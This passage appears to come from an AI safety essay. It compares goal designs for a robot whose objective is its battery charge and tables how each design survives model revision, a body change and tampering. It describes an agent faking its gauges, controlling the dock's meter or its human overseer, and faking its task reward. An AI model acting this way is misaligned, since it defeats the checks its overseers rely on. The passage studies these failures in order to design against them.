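For a robot with a maintenance crew, the most promising design is a goal defined over the battery charge the robot infers, with uncertainty about that charge included in the score. The robot would judge plans by its present model and compare its own gauges with a meter in the dock. After a change of model, its software would use trusted measurements to locate the charge in the new model, and a person would decide what the goal means for a new body. This design fails if the robot can control the dock's meter or the person, as an agent that builds its own hardware probably could.

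| Design | Does it survive a revised model of the outside world? | Does it survive a changed body? | How does it stand up to tampering? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal over one gauge reading | Yes | The goal stays defined but may lose its purpose | Badly, once the agent can fake the gauge and avoid the consequences |
| Goal over the inferred charge | Only if someone can find the charge in the new model | Only with a new definition of charge | Well, if present beliefs judge the plan and uncertainty counts |
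| Old model kept to interpret the readings | Yes | No, if the old model misreads the new body | Badly against tricks that the old model doesn't represent |
| Goal over several gauges that check one another | Yes, if the checks don't depend on the outside model | Only after recalibrating the gauges and the checks | Well, unless the agent can fake them all |
| Goal over a sealed or costly gauge | Yes | Only if someone can replace or recalibrate it | Well, until the agent finds a cheap way around the barrier |
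| Values learned before tampering is possible | Only if the values carry over to the new model | Only if someone updates the values | Well, if the values concern charge and later learning doesn't erode them |
| Running on the variable, without a gauge | The dependence does, but the plans need relearning | Often, if the new body needs the same resource | There is no gauge to fake, but the agent may fake its task reward |
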